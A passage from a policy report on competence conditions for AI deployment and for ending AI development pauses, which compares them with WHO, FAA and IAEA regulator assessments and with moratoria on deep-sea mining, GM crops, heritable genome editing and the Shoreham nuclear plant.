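- Regulatory alignment readiness, such as consent procedures and a legal basis for sharing data.

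The assessors choose between no-go, pilot only and broader deployment, and they reassess at each later stage. They use no scores or fixed cut-offs. A missing legal basis for sharing data might stop a project outright, while a shortage of trained operators might only keep it small. The pilot-only option helps because institutions learn by operating. An agency can work out its referral procedures while the system reaches only a few schools.

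It is unknown whether the five dimensions predict success. Legara and colleagues drew them from the two projects they use as illustrations, and say that independent teams need to repeat the work in other countries and sectors. Both projects belonged to an institution that noticed its own gaps and held back, but an agency with weaker reviewers might rate itself ready and go ahead. Self-assessment may therefore work worst in the agencies that most need it, so the outside reviewer is important.

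Gandhi and colleagues move the assessment to the national level, because the same AI model can do more harm where hospitals are overstretched or organisations are slow to install security fixes. Their framework has indicators for a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. They include state capacity under vulnerability and suggest measuring it by tax revenue, control of territory and the impartiality of public services. A developer could use the results to decide, for example, how readily a model should refuse suspicious requests in a given country. Such settings would not protect a poorly defended country from an attacker who uses the model in another country.

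Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia and found specific weaknesses, including in stockpiles for health emergencies. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody had defined how much resilience is enough. A competence condition needs that standard. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can show that a country is doing better than others but not that it is ready. Gandhi and colleagues also left out the risk of losing control of an AI system, because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's defences against it.

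### Pauses and what would end them

Loss of control is a central worry behind proposals to pause AI development. A pause applies to good and bad developers alike, so any judgement about competence has to be part of the conditions for ending it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which has over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports lifting it and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The words "will be done" make institutional competence relevant, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies would use it. However, the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is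 a consensus, and experts could argue for years about how much agreement is enough. Public support is a reasonable requirement for other reasons, but it is poor evidence of competence.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a much fuller answer. Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under approval and monitoring. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would govern the agreement. The ban could last for decades, and they suggest that the conditions for lifting it might include:

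- a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

The last of these is a competence condition for a single future institution. The first requires a track record, which outsiders could check. But researchers would have to earn that record on weaker systems, and it is a doubtful predictor of success on more advanced ones. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity might not recover from a failure. The ban could also end without anyone meeting the conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders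 who feared a secret project elsewhere might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that society and alignment research could keep up. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that a pause would be credible only if the terms made clear what would start it, what would end it and who would judge, but it did not propose an answer to any of these questions.

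Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, addresses this gap in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, asking what alignment research must achieve before development resumes, how well people must understand the inner workings of AI systems, and which governance bodies must exist. Without such requirements, Hahn argues, a pause is "merely a deferral". Scientific American also found that Anthropic gave few specifics, and quoted a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown. Anthropic was describing what a pause would need and promised to work on the open questions with others, but its description is not detailed enough for governments to run a pause.

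Hahn also questions whether time would help. Policymakers and regulators already use AI to do research and weigh evidence, and they would presumably keep using existing models during a pause. If this weakens their own judgement, institutions could become less competent during a period meant to let them improve. Hahn offers no measurements of this effect, but the possibility is a good reason for an exit condition to require evidence of competence and not just a set number of years.

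A month after Hahn's article, over 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier"; Willison gives a later count of 1,324. TheZvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want governments and companies to become capable of a coordinated slowdown, but do not ask for one now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), coordination is needed because slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

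A request to build tools does not need a condition for ending a slowdown, and leaving one out helped attract signatures. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed and wrote that the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who writes as viemccoy also signed, but opposes stopping and fears a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed". TheZvi defends the careful wording because it lets people support preparation without agreeing on the dangers. If anyone uses the tools, the disagreement will return, because Carroll and viemccoy would probably want very different evidence before a slowdown ended.

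Until people agree on that evidence, a great deal depends on whether a pause continues or ends by default. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the ban continues until somebody shows that there is a consensus, so it stays in place while people are in doubt. A halt under ARI's emergency power lapses in the same situation unless officials go to court. Negotiators who cannot agree on exit criteria could at least decide who has to act to keep a pause going.

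### Time to prepare instead of a test

Adaptation buffers are a rival design that gives society time to prepare without requiring anyone to pass a test. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes a buffer as the period from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability until it is widely available. The first model with a given ability is expensive, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ after a little over four years.

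Toner therefore thinks that trying to keep such a capability from terrorists indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

During the buffer, defenders have a good idea of what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train power grid operators, add the newest AI to defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner thinks they could get more time to prepare if a capability's wide release were delayed for a while or if the capability were forecast earlier.

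This approach avoids false refusals, and nobody has to decide who is competent. But the buffer runs out whether or not hospitals and power companies are ready, and its length is uncertain. Toner writes that an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the lead of the most capable models over freely downloadable ones at a few months. A few months might be long enough to fix a known software flaw, but probably not to retrain the staff of every water company.

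Toner accepts that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, and she does not offer it as a defence against AI systems taking over. Societies have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than people. Scher and colleagues doubt that the strategy is enough even against misuse. Some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers may act before defenders are ready.

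A buffer is useful only if society can act during it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess risks, look for possible responses, carry out the best ones, and measure whether they worked. It defines resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going, so resilience in this sense is a form of institutional competence.

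The measurements from the last step could also connect the two designs. For example, a government could set a one-year buffer and extend it once if hospitals failed an exercise, provided that the capability had not already spread. The government would currently have few results on which to base that decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested".

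## Existing competence requirements for vaccines, aviation and nuclear power

Assessors have judged institutional competence in older industries for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) checks whether a country's medicines regulator is good enough for vaccines made there to enter United Nations supply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign aviation regulators are good enough for their airlines to expand in the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews how well a country has prepared for its first nuclear power plant. WHO and the FAA can limit companies' access to a market if their country's regulator falls short, but the IAEA can only give advice.

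| | Vaccines | Aviation | Nuclear newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | WHO staff and experts from other countries' regulators | FAA inspectors and a lawyer | IAEA staff and outside experts |
| Checklist | The regulatory system and eight functions | Eight elements of safety oversight | 19 infrastructure issues |
| Result | Level 1 to 4 | Category 1 or 2 | Recommendations without a grade |
| What a good result permits | Manufacturers may apply to supply UN agencies | Airlines may start or expand US services | Nothing, formally |
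| How a country can lose it | Reassessment every three to seven years, or after an incident | Reassessment at any time | There is nothing to lose |

### How WHO grades vaccine regulators

UN agencies such as UNICEF rely on WHO to tell them which vaccines meet international standards. WHO examines each vaccine in a process called prequalification, but it depends on the regulator in the producing country to keep inspecting the factory and checking batches. WHO's *Regulatory Agencies* therefore allows a manufacturer to apply only if that regulator is "functional" or has reached at least maturity level 3 on a four-level scale. A draft procedure from WHO (2026) requires the regulator to reach level 3 and maintain it.

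The levels come from WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool, which WHO (2023) explains in a manual for assessors. For vaccines, the tool covers the regulatory system as a whole and eight functions:

- licensing products
- monitoring side effects
- watching the market
- licensing companies
- inspection
- laboratory testing
- oversight of clinical trials
- lot release, which means checking each batch before it goes on sale.

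Each function has a list of detailed requirements, each assigned to one of the four levels. Independence from manufacturers, for example, is a level 2 requirement. Assessors check this by looking at organisation charts and at documents that define the regulator's duties. These can show that the regulator does not report to a vaccine company, but not whether a company has hidden influence over it.

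Assessors give full marks for a requirement only if the regulator has met it consistently over time. If the regulator started meeting it recently, they score the requirement as partially implemented. To reach level 3 in a function, a regulator must fully meet all the level 1 and level 2 requirements and 90 percent of those at level 3. It must also have started on the rest and have a plan to finish them within a year. The overall grade is the lowest grade in any function, so a regulator with an excellent laboratory but poor inspections still gets a low grade.

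This strictness leads to false refusals. Azatyan (2022), a WHO official, reported that only 56 countries, or 29 percent, had reached level 3 or 4. A manufacturer in any other country could not qualify through level 3, however good its factory was. WHO accepts that level 3 may be unrealistic for some poor countries. It advises them to concentrate on the most valuable functions and rely on stronger regulators' decisions for the rest.

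The assessment starts when the regulator scores itself and uploads its evidence. WHO checks these scores and then sends a team of its own staff and outside experts. Nobody who has helped the regulator prepare should join the team, and the regulator can object to any outside member with good reason. The assessors discuss the scores with the regulator's staff and may change them, but WHO makes the final decision, subject to appeal. WHO keeps the full report confidential unless the country agrees to release it. WHO's public *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026) shows which regulators have reached the top two levels.

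According to the manual, the tool "does not generally define or directly assess expected competencies" of staff. Assessors infer these from the regulator's work, although WHO may also send someone to watch the regulator's inspectors at a factory. WHO normally skips this observation for regulators that are active members of an international inspection scheme.

WHO has since created a higher status for regulators, called a WHO-listed authority. Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits* explains that a regulator must first reach level 3 and then pass a separate evaluation of its performance. Under the 2026 draft, WHO could accept the product reviews of an authority listed for all functions, but it would do a full review itself if the regulator had only reached level 3. WHO evidently does not regard level 3 as enough evidence to rely on everything a regulator does.

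### What WHO's approval of China's regulator missed

In April 2014, WHO experts evaluated China's vaccine regulator and found that it met or exceeded all their criteria. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said that WHO was therefore confident in the quality, safety and effectiveness of vaccines made in China.

Four years later, investigators from the State Council, China's cabinet, found that the manufacturer Changchun Changsheng had seriously violated production rules for its rabies vaccine. According to China Daily's *State Council* (2018), the violations began in April 2014, the month of WHO's evaluation. The company had used expired ingredients and faked production dates. *Vaccine company doctored records* (Yang, 2018) adds that it mixed several batches of vaccine fluid to save money and fabricated records to hide this. Rabies Bulletin Europe (2018) reported in October that the company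 had been fined $1.3 billion.

The 2014 evaluation used an earlier set of WHO criteria, since the current benchmarking tool was introduced in 2016. WHO describes a functional regulator as one that publishes its licensing requirements, monitors vaccines in use, releases batches, uses a national laboratory, inspects factories regularly and evaluates clinical performance. The evaluation covered the regulator's ability to do this work. It did not certify individual companies, and a Chinese manufacturer seeking prequalification still had to submit each product to WHO. Chan's statement about Chinese vaccines in general went well beyond this evidence. A regulator that inspects a factory regularly may still miss fraud if its inspectors rely on records the company has falsified.

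It is hard to blame the assessors for overlooking the fraud, which had barely begun at the time. But the fraud continued for the next four years, which counts against the regulator. WHO (2018) defended the regulator, saying that China's checks were working, since an unannounced inspection had caught the company and the authorities had withheld all the vaccines involved.

The defence is partly right, because some companies will cheat even under a competent regulator, which has to catch them. But China Daily's *Vaccine producer under investigation* (2018) reports that the inspection followed a tip-off. Less than two weeks after WHO's statement, the State Council's investigators promised to recall substandard vaccines already sold in China and abroad. So the routine checks had failed for years. The regulator deserves credit for acting on the tip-off, but it needed somebody to come forward before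 it caught the company.

Under WHO's current manual, an incident that casts doubt on a regulator should lead to a follow-up visit or a new assessment before the next scheduled one, which addresses part of this problem. But the assessors get most of their documents from the regulator, and an official always accompanies them on visits. They could learn more by asking how long past violations lasted before anyone found them, and whether routine inspections or outsiders uncovered them. The scandal shows that a regulator can meet every criterion and then miss a serious fraud for four years, though a single case cannot show how often WHO's assessments are wrong.

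### How the FAA rates foreign regulators

The American system for rating foreign aviation regulators starts when a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States. The Department of Transportation asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator can certify and supervise it. An FAA team, which includes safety inspectors and an aviation lawyer, usually spends a week with the regulator. The team works from a published checklist based on the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

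The checklist has eight parts. Five cover what a regulator needs before it can do its job: aviation laws, detailed regulations, an organisation to carry them out, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover the job itself, which is licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. A country gets Category 1 if it meets the standards for all eight parts and Category 2 if it fails any of them. If the first results are bad, the FAA holds final discussions where the regulator can present its corrections before the rating becomes public.

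Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but cannot add any, and airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start. These limits apply even to a well-run airline if its regulator is weak. That is unfair to the airline, but it gives a powerful domestic industry a reason to press the government for a better regulator.

Mexico recently lost and regained its top safety rating. In May 2021, the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2 after a reassessment (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*, 2021). Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names. The FAA also increased its scrutiny of the Mexican flights that continued. It restored the top rating in September 2023, after the two regulators had worked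 together for more than two years and the FAA had sent experts to Mexico several times to help solve the problems (*Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023).

Thailand waited much longer to regain its rating. According to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), the FAA downgraded the country in 2015, partly because its regulator had too few technical officers, and restored the rating in April 2025. These cases show that the FAA is willing to withdraw a good rating and that a country can earn it back, but not how much safer flying became. The penalty is also oddly mild as a response to immediate danger, since existing flights continue. It mainly stops an airline from growing faster than its regulator can supervise it.

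The FAA publishes the rating but not its detailed written report, which goes to the country's regulator and to other American officials. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* notes that the FAA gave no specific reasons for that downgrade beyond a failure to meet international standards. Outsiders can see that a regulator has failed but may not learn which of the eight elements was missing. The programme also covers only foreign regulators, so it was no check on the FAA's own failures over the Boeing 737 MAX.

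### Do better audit scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO runs a much broader audit programme, which assesses its member states on the same eight elements. ICAO (2025) reports that it has audited 187 states under the current approach. Auditors work through a long list of questions, and the main score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, according to the aviation software vendor Aviatize. Anyone can compare states' scores online through ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

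A percentage gives more detail than the FAA's two categories, but it can hide a dangerous gap. A state could have excellent laws and training manuals but almost no working inspectors, and still get a respectable total score. ICAO partly deals with this by reporting scores for each element and identifying significant safety concerns separately.

There is some evidence that the scores are related to safety. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO report which found that states' audit scores correlated with accident rates. By the end of 2010, the programme had audited 93 percent of member states, whose airlines accounted for 99 percent of the world's air traffic. The finding is encouraging because competence assessments rarely come with any outcome data.

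This is still weak evidence that the audits predict accidents. ICAO was evaluating its own programme, and a correlation between countries could have other causes. Rich countries can afford more inspectors, but also newer aircraft, better runways and better weather forecasting. Audit scores might therefore add little to what we could learn from a country's income. A better test would compare countries with similar wealth, aircraft and traffic, although many of them would go years without a fatal accident.

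### How the IAEA reviews nuclear newcomers

The IAEA's approach starts before a country has decided to build anything. IAEA's *Milestones Approach* divides the work into three phases, which together usually take 10 to 15 years. In phase 1, the country studies whether it wants nuclear power. In phase 2, it passes laws, sets up a regulator and an operating company, and prepares to sign a contract. In phase 3, it builds the plant. Each phase ends in a milestone:

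1. The country is ready to make an informed commitment to nuclear power.
2. It is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract.
3. It is ready to operate the plant.

At each milestone, the country checks its progress on 19 issues, including safety, funding, the electricity grid, staff, emergency planning and radioactive waste. The list is far wider than the FAA's because it covers the government and the future operator as well as the regulator.

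A state that wants an outside opinion can ask the IAEA for an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review. The state first evaluates itself on all 19 issues and sends the IAEA its supporting documents. After a preparatory visit, a team of typically eight to 11 people makes the main visit and interviews officials. The team leaves a draft report with recommendations, which the state is supposed to turn into an action plan. Between 18 and 30 months later, a follow-up team checks what the state has done.

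The IAEA's *Guidelines for Preparing and Conducting an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2017) states that the review is not an audit and that its results are not a "release stamp" for the country's work. For example, the team can confirm that officials looked for possible sites and set criteria for choosing one, but not that the criteria were good enough. Judging the criteria would require a separate review by specialists.

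Aline des Cloizeaux, who directs the IAEA's nuclear power division, repeated the point when a team visited Rwanda in March 2026. The New Times reported her saying that the review does not approve or certify Rwanda's readiness. Rwanda planned to have a plant running by 2030, but she said that some time in the 2030s was more realistic.

The IAEA had carried out 30 of its nuclear infrastructure reviews in 21 countries by April 2020. Its *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, which covers the first ten years, describes recurring faults in the states' self-evaluations. Some states made claims without evidence, some left out important ministries, and others cited laws as proof that they had met conditions about practice. The IAEA responded that a nuclear law can give a regulator its duties, but to prepare the regulator to carry them out, a state also has to recruit and train staff,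 issue regulations and set up a management system.

More seriously, the visiting teams also found that several countries were moving ahead with their power plant projects before the institutions they needed were in place. The IAEA warned that this could cause delays and extra costs, but it had no power to stop the work. Under a binding condition, the same finding could have held up the next contract or the fuel loading until the institutions were ready.

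### How binding force affects candour

A binding assessment gives an institution a reason to hide its weaknesses. According to WHO's manual, countries usually ask for formal benchmarking either to find out what they need to improve or to gain official recognition. A regulator that wants recognition has reason to hide the problems it should show assessors if it wants help. Because the same procedure serves both purposes, WHO may have trouble telling a strong regulator from one that has only prepared well for the assessment.

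The assessor may also withhold criticism. WHO benchmarks a regulator only when the country requests it, and needs the country's cooperation for years afterwards. Under the benchmarking manual, teams should emphasise the regulator's strengths and brief senior officials privately before the closing meeting, partly to avoid offending them. This is sensible if the aim is to keep a country working on its problems, but it could make a bad result harder to deliver.

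The FAA is in a stronger position because it controls access to a market that foreign airlines want. It can reassess a country whenever it has doubts, and it can use other reliable sources instead of visiting. This independence probably makes it easier for the FAA to announce an unwelcome verdict, as it did with Mexico. However, the FAA then helped Mexico fix the problems and decided whether the fixes were good enough. WHO better protects against assessors who want their own advice to look successful, because it bars people who helped a regulator from the team that assesses it.

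Advisory reviews carry no formal penalty, which should encourage candour and sometimes does. The IAEA found that some states requested a review knowing that they did not yet meet all the conditions, because they wanted help planning the remaining work. Others waited until they had done nearly everything and used the review to show that they were ready. The poor self-evaluations suggest that removing the formal penalty is not enough to make states candid. Some of the faults may be honest misunderstandings, but governments also care about their reputation with voters, lenders and neighbours. An advisory review can also come too early or be ignored, and the IAEA's review of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima did not prevent the accident.

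Publishing the reports creates a similar conflict. Since 2017 the IAEA has published each one 90 days after delivery unless the state objects in writing. The IAEA lists 25 states that have hosted reviews, but a 2025 version of its website had reports for only 16. Most of the other nine had their reviews before the rule changed, although Saudi Arabia's took place in 2018. Two of the nine, Bangladesh and Türkiye, had begun building reactors by 2021. Confidentiality may have made officials more open with the visiting team, but it left neighbouring countries and the public without the team's findings.

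A government designing a competence condition could have one team give the institution confidential advice and a different team later decide whether it had passed. The advisers would share only evidence of immediate danger with the deciding team, so that the institution could admit its problems without losing its licence. The deciding team would then need evidence beyond what the institution submitted, such as findings from unannounced inspections and reports from employees.

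## Moratoria and licences that wait for adequate governance

WHO, the FAA and the IAEA assess institutions against standing checklists. Other competence conditions arise from disputes in which people want an activity stopped until the institutions in charge of it improve. Four such cases have run long enough to show what happened to the condition: deep-seabed mining, genetically modified (GM) crops in India, the editing of embryos meant to become children, and the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York. No institution in these cases improved, passed an agreed test and then went ahead.

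| | What had to be true first | Who was to judge | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea mining | Risks understood, protection ensured, and other conditions | Nobody named | No binding halt, and the United States is proceeding under its own law |
| GM crops in India | Gaps in regulation closed | Nobody named | The halt never became binding, but one crop is stuck in court |
| Heritable genome editing | Precise, reliable editing and a competent national regulator | Each country, with international advice | Professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium |
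| Shoreham | A workable emergency plan | The NRC | The plant got its licence but never ran commercially |

### Deep-sea mining

Several companies want to collect metals from the ocean floor, much of which lies beyond any country's waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulates mining there and must protect the marine environment. By 2021 the ISA had approved 30 exploration licences and was drafting rules for commercial mining. That September, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), including governments and conservation groups, voted for a moratorium on deep-sea mining. Environmental Law Reporter's *IUCN Conference Overwhelmingly Supports Ban on Deep-Sea Mining* reports that governments and agencies voted 81 to 18 in favour and that the motion was not legally binding.

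IUCN's resolution *Protection of deep-ocean ecosystems and biodiversity through a moratorium on seabed mining* asks states to support a halt "unless and until" four groups of conditions are met. An outsider could check some of them, such as whether the public has been consulted and whether independent experts can review decisions. Others are harder to check. Mining must wait until its environmental, social, cultural and economic risks are "comprehensively understood", and scientists might never agree that this point has been reached. Another condition requires policies to reduce demand for newly mined metals and improve mining on land, which even a perfect seabed regulator could not bring about.

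IUCN's members also wanted the ISA reformed to make its decisions transparent and accountable, but they put this in a separate clause, so the moratorium could formally end without that reform. The moratorium also covers the adoption of the ISA's commercial mining rules. It is hard to show that a regulator can protect the seabed before it has any rules to enforce, so the ISA would have to make its case using draft rules.

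Meanwhile, the ISA was under pressure to license mining. In June 2021 the Pacific state of Nauru had given notice that it intended to start mining, which triggered a two-year deadline. After that, according to Mongabay's *Deep sea mining gets a resounding rejection from conservation authorities* (2021), the ISA would have to grant a licence under whatever regulations existed. In a later progress report, IUCN complained of a rush to finish the rules by summer 2023 and of the ISA's lack of transparency, and said the word "moratorium" was putting off some potential supporters. The two years ended with the rules unfinished and no mining licence issued.

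The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been working with Nauru, then turned to the United States, which never ratified the convention. In 2025 the company began applying to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to mine in international waters under an American law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision by mid-December 2026 on an exploration licence and a permit for commercial mining.

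NOAA had already certified the exploration application, and two conservation groups sued over the certification in September. One of them alleges, in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), that NOAA published none of the relevant documents, including information on whether the company meets the legal requirements for a licence. If so, the public cannot check the evidence about the applicant. IUCN made much the same complaint about the ISA.

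The United States is also opening its own waters, where the ISA has no authority. *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (The Northern Miner, 2026) reports that a judge threw out the federal fisheries agency's approval of a lease sale off American Samoa, but the auction was still set for that week. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. Although only the application for international waters bypasses the ISA, both projects go against IUCN's resolution, which asked states to act individually as well as through international bodies.

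### Genetically modified crops in India

In 2004 Gene Campaign, an Indian society of lawyers, scientists and farmers, asked the Supreme Court to suspend approvals of GM crops until the country had a sound system of regulation and monitoring. In May 2012 the Court appointed a committee of scientists to advise it on field trials of GM crops. The judge B. V. Nagarathna (2024) quotes the committee's findings at length in *Gene Campaign & Another versus Union of India & Others*.

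In an interim report that October, the members unanimously judged the system inadequate. They thought the regulators had too few qualified full-time staff and left many field trials to the companies seeking approval. They wanted all trials stopped until this changed. They also proposed a ten-year moratorium on trials of food crops with Bt genes, which make a plant produce its own insecticide.

In the final report of June 2013, five of the six members again recommended halting trials until India had closed "major gaps in the regulatory system". They based this on safety files that companies had submitted and the regulator, the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC), had accepted. It had frequently accepted conclusions drawn from incomplete data or without proper statistics, and several files would probably have failed international guidelines. This is unusually good evidence about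 competence because it shows what the regulator did with real applications.

The five members wanted four changes:

- a permanent secretariat of scientists, set up with help from Norway's regulator
- an end to conflicts of interest among the regulators
- certified trial sites with proper monitoring and restricted access
- early attention to the public's views and to social and economic effects.

Anyone could check whether the secretariat existed, but the members did not specify how well it had to work or who would decide whether the gaps had been closed. They also recommended a complete ban on herbicide-tolerant crops, partly because these would take weeding jobs from poor rural workers. That objection would apply no matter how good the regulator became. Mixing it with the competence condition probably made the whole report easier to dismiss. Down To Earth's *Why experts want GM freeze* reports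 that the biotechnology industry called the recommendations "anti-science" and that the agriculture ministry had already called the interim report unscientific.

The sixth member, Rajendra Paroda, dissented. The Court had appointed him after the interim report to fill a vacancy, at the industry's insistence, and one of his organisation's programmes promoted GM technology. Paroda accused his colleagues of an ideological stance against GM crops and wrote that a moratorium would "harm Indian science enormously". Yet he too wanted a permanent scientific staff, approved trial sites, better inspections and urgent work on guidelines for environmental risk. The main practical disagreement was that he would let trials continue under existing rules while these changes were made, and the other five would stop them. Both sides agreed that greenhouses could not replace outdoor tests, so a halt would also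 stop scientists from learning how the crops behave in the field.

The government sided with Paroda. In Lok Sabha's *Committee on GM Crops* (2014), a written answer to parliament, the environment minister stated that trials should continue "in the national interest" and that neither the government nor the Court had banned them. The committee could only advise, and Justice Sanjay Karol, who heard the case with Nagarathna, later pointed out that a court is not bound by experts it has appointed.

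The same argument arose over a mustard hybrid developed at the University of Delhi. *India drags feet on GM mustard approval* (The Western Producer, 2017) reports that the environment ministry froze the hybrid's release after protests, although an expert panel had given it technical clearance the year before. The regulator approved it in October 2022. *SC orders status quo on sowing of GM mustard* (Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee) reports that the Supreme Court soon told the government not to allow planting until the next hearing.

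In July 2024 the two judges disagreed about the approval. Nagarathna would have quashed it. She found that the regulator had relied on an expert group that used only foreign studies and was led by the regulator's own co-chairman. She also doubted that anyone could enforce the condition forbidding farmers to spray herbicide on the crop. Karol would have let the field trials continue under strict monitoring, because the regulator was an expert body and judges were poorly placed to second-guess it. Both ordered the government to write a national policy on GM crops and check experts for conflicts of interest, and they referred the dispute over the approval to a new bench.

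Nagarathna's doubt about enforcement has some support. In *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026), the Centre for Civil Society, an Indian think tank, estimates that sales of illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton rose from 3.5 million packets in 2017 to 7.5 million in 2020–21. Hindustan Times' *Why unapproved HTBt cotton production is spreading across India* (2026) reports that the crop is still spreading. Australia judged the risk from a GM Indian mustard negligible and licensed it in the same month as India's approval. An Australian study of the plant may be useful in India, but it can't show whether Indian officials could stop a farmer from spraying herbicide.

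The mustard case is still unresolved. LawChakra's *Supreme Court Delays Hearing on GM Mustard Case Until April 15* reports that a three-judge bench put off a hearing in March 2025 because the government's lawyer wanted more time. In 2026 a panel of ministers began its own review, according to Agro & Food Processing's *Ministerial Panel to Review GM Mustard as India Reconsiders Stance*. Bt cotton remains the only GM crop that Indian farmers can legally grow.

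### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing makes changes to DNA that a child can pass on to later generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. After his announcement, the US National Academy of Medicine, the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission, which published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in 2020.

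The commission kept the technical and institutional questions apart. Nobody should attempt a pregnancy until researchers could make precise changes to embryos reliably and without unwanted ones. Separately, any country considering clinical use should have competent regulatory bodies that would, among other things:

- review the science and ethics of each application individually
- take account of independent international assessments of the technique
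- give notice of applications and publish details of approvals without identifying families
- adopt standards for clinics before any treatment begins
- investigate reported violations and impose sanctions.

This is the most concrete of the four conditions because it describes work that somebody must do. Each country would still judge its own regulator. The commission proposed an international scientific panel to assess the technology, but the panel could find that editing was safe without knowing whether a particular country would catch a rogue clinic. The organisers of an international scientific summit in London concluded in 2023 that the necessary governance was not yet in place.

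A regulator can hardly show that it enforces rules on genome editing before anyone is allowed to do it, but it can show how it has handled a similar technology. Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015. The technique replaces faulty DNA in the cell's energy-producing parts, and daughters can pass the change on. The fertility regulator licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, and approved patients one at a time. In 2025 doctors reported eight births. This record is relevant to genome editing because the same regulator would review similar clinics, embryos and long-term risks, although eight births are too few to reveal rare harms.

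In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. A fixed period is easy to verify and gives researchers and governments time to work, but it could end before any country has trained inspectors.

In an earlier proposal, published in *Nature* in 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues suggested a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a specific use only if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries, openly examined the case for that use and established that its own society broadly agreed.

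### Shoreham and the difference between inability and refusal

The Long Island Lighting Company was building the Shoreham plant when the accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to change its rules. From 1980, the NRC required reasonable assurance that people near a reactor could and would be protected in an emergency. In practice this meant detailed plans for the area within about ten miles, which normally depended on local police and officials.

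Suffolk County, where the plant stood, began to prepare a plan but decided in 1983 that no plan could work. Long Island is narrow, and people leaving its eastern end would have had to drive towards the reactor. The county refused to take part in planning, and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported it. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and help with an evacuation. State courts ruled that the company had no legal authority to do police work.

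The dispute combined two issues that need different evidence. The county claimed that evacuation was impossible, which engineers could test with traffic models and exercises. It also refused to help, which made any plan worse. A regulator that only counted the missing signatures would have treated a county that was unable to protect its residents the same as one that was able but unwilling to cooperate.

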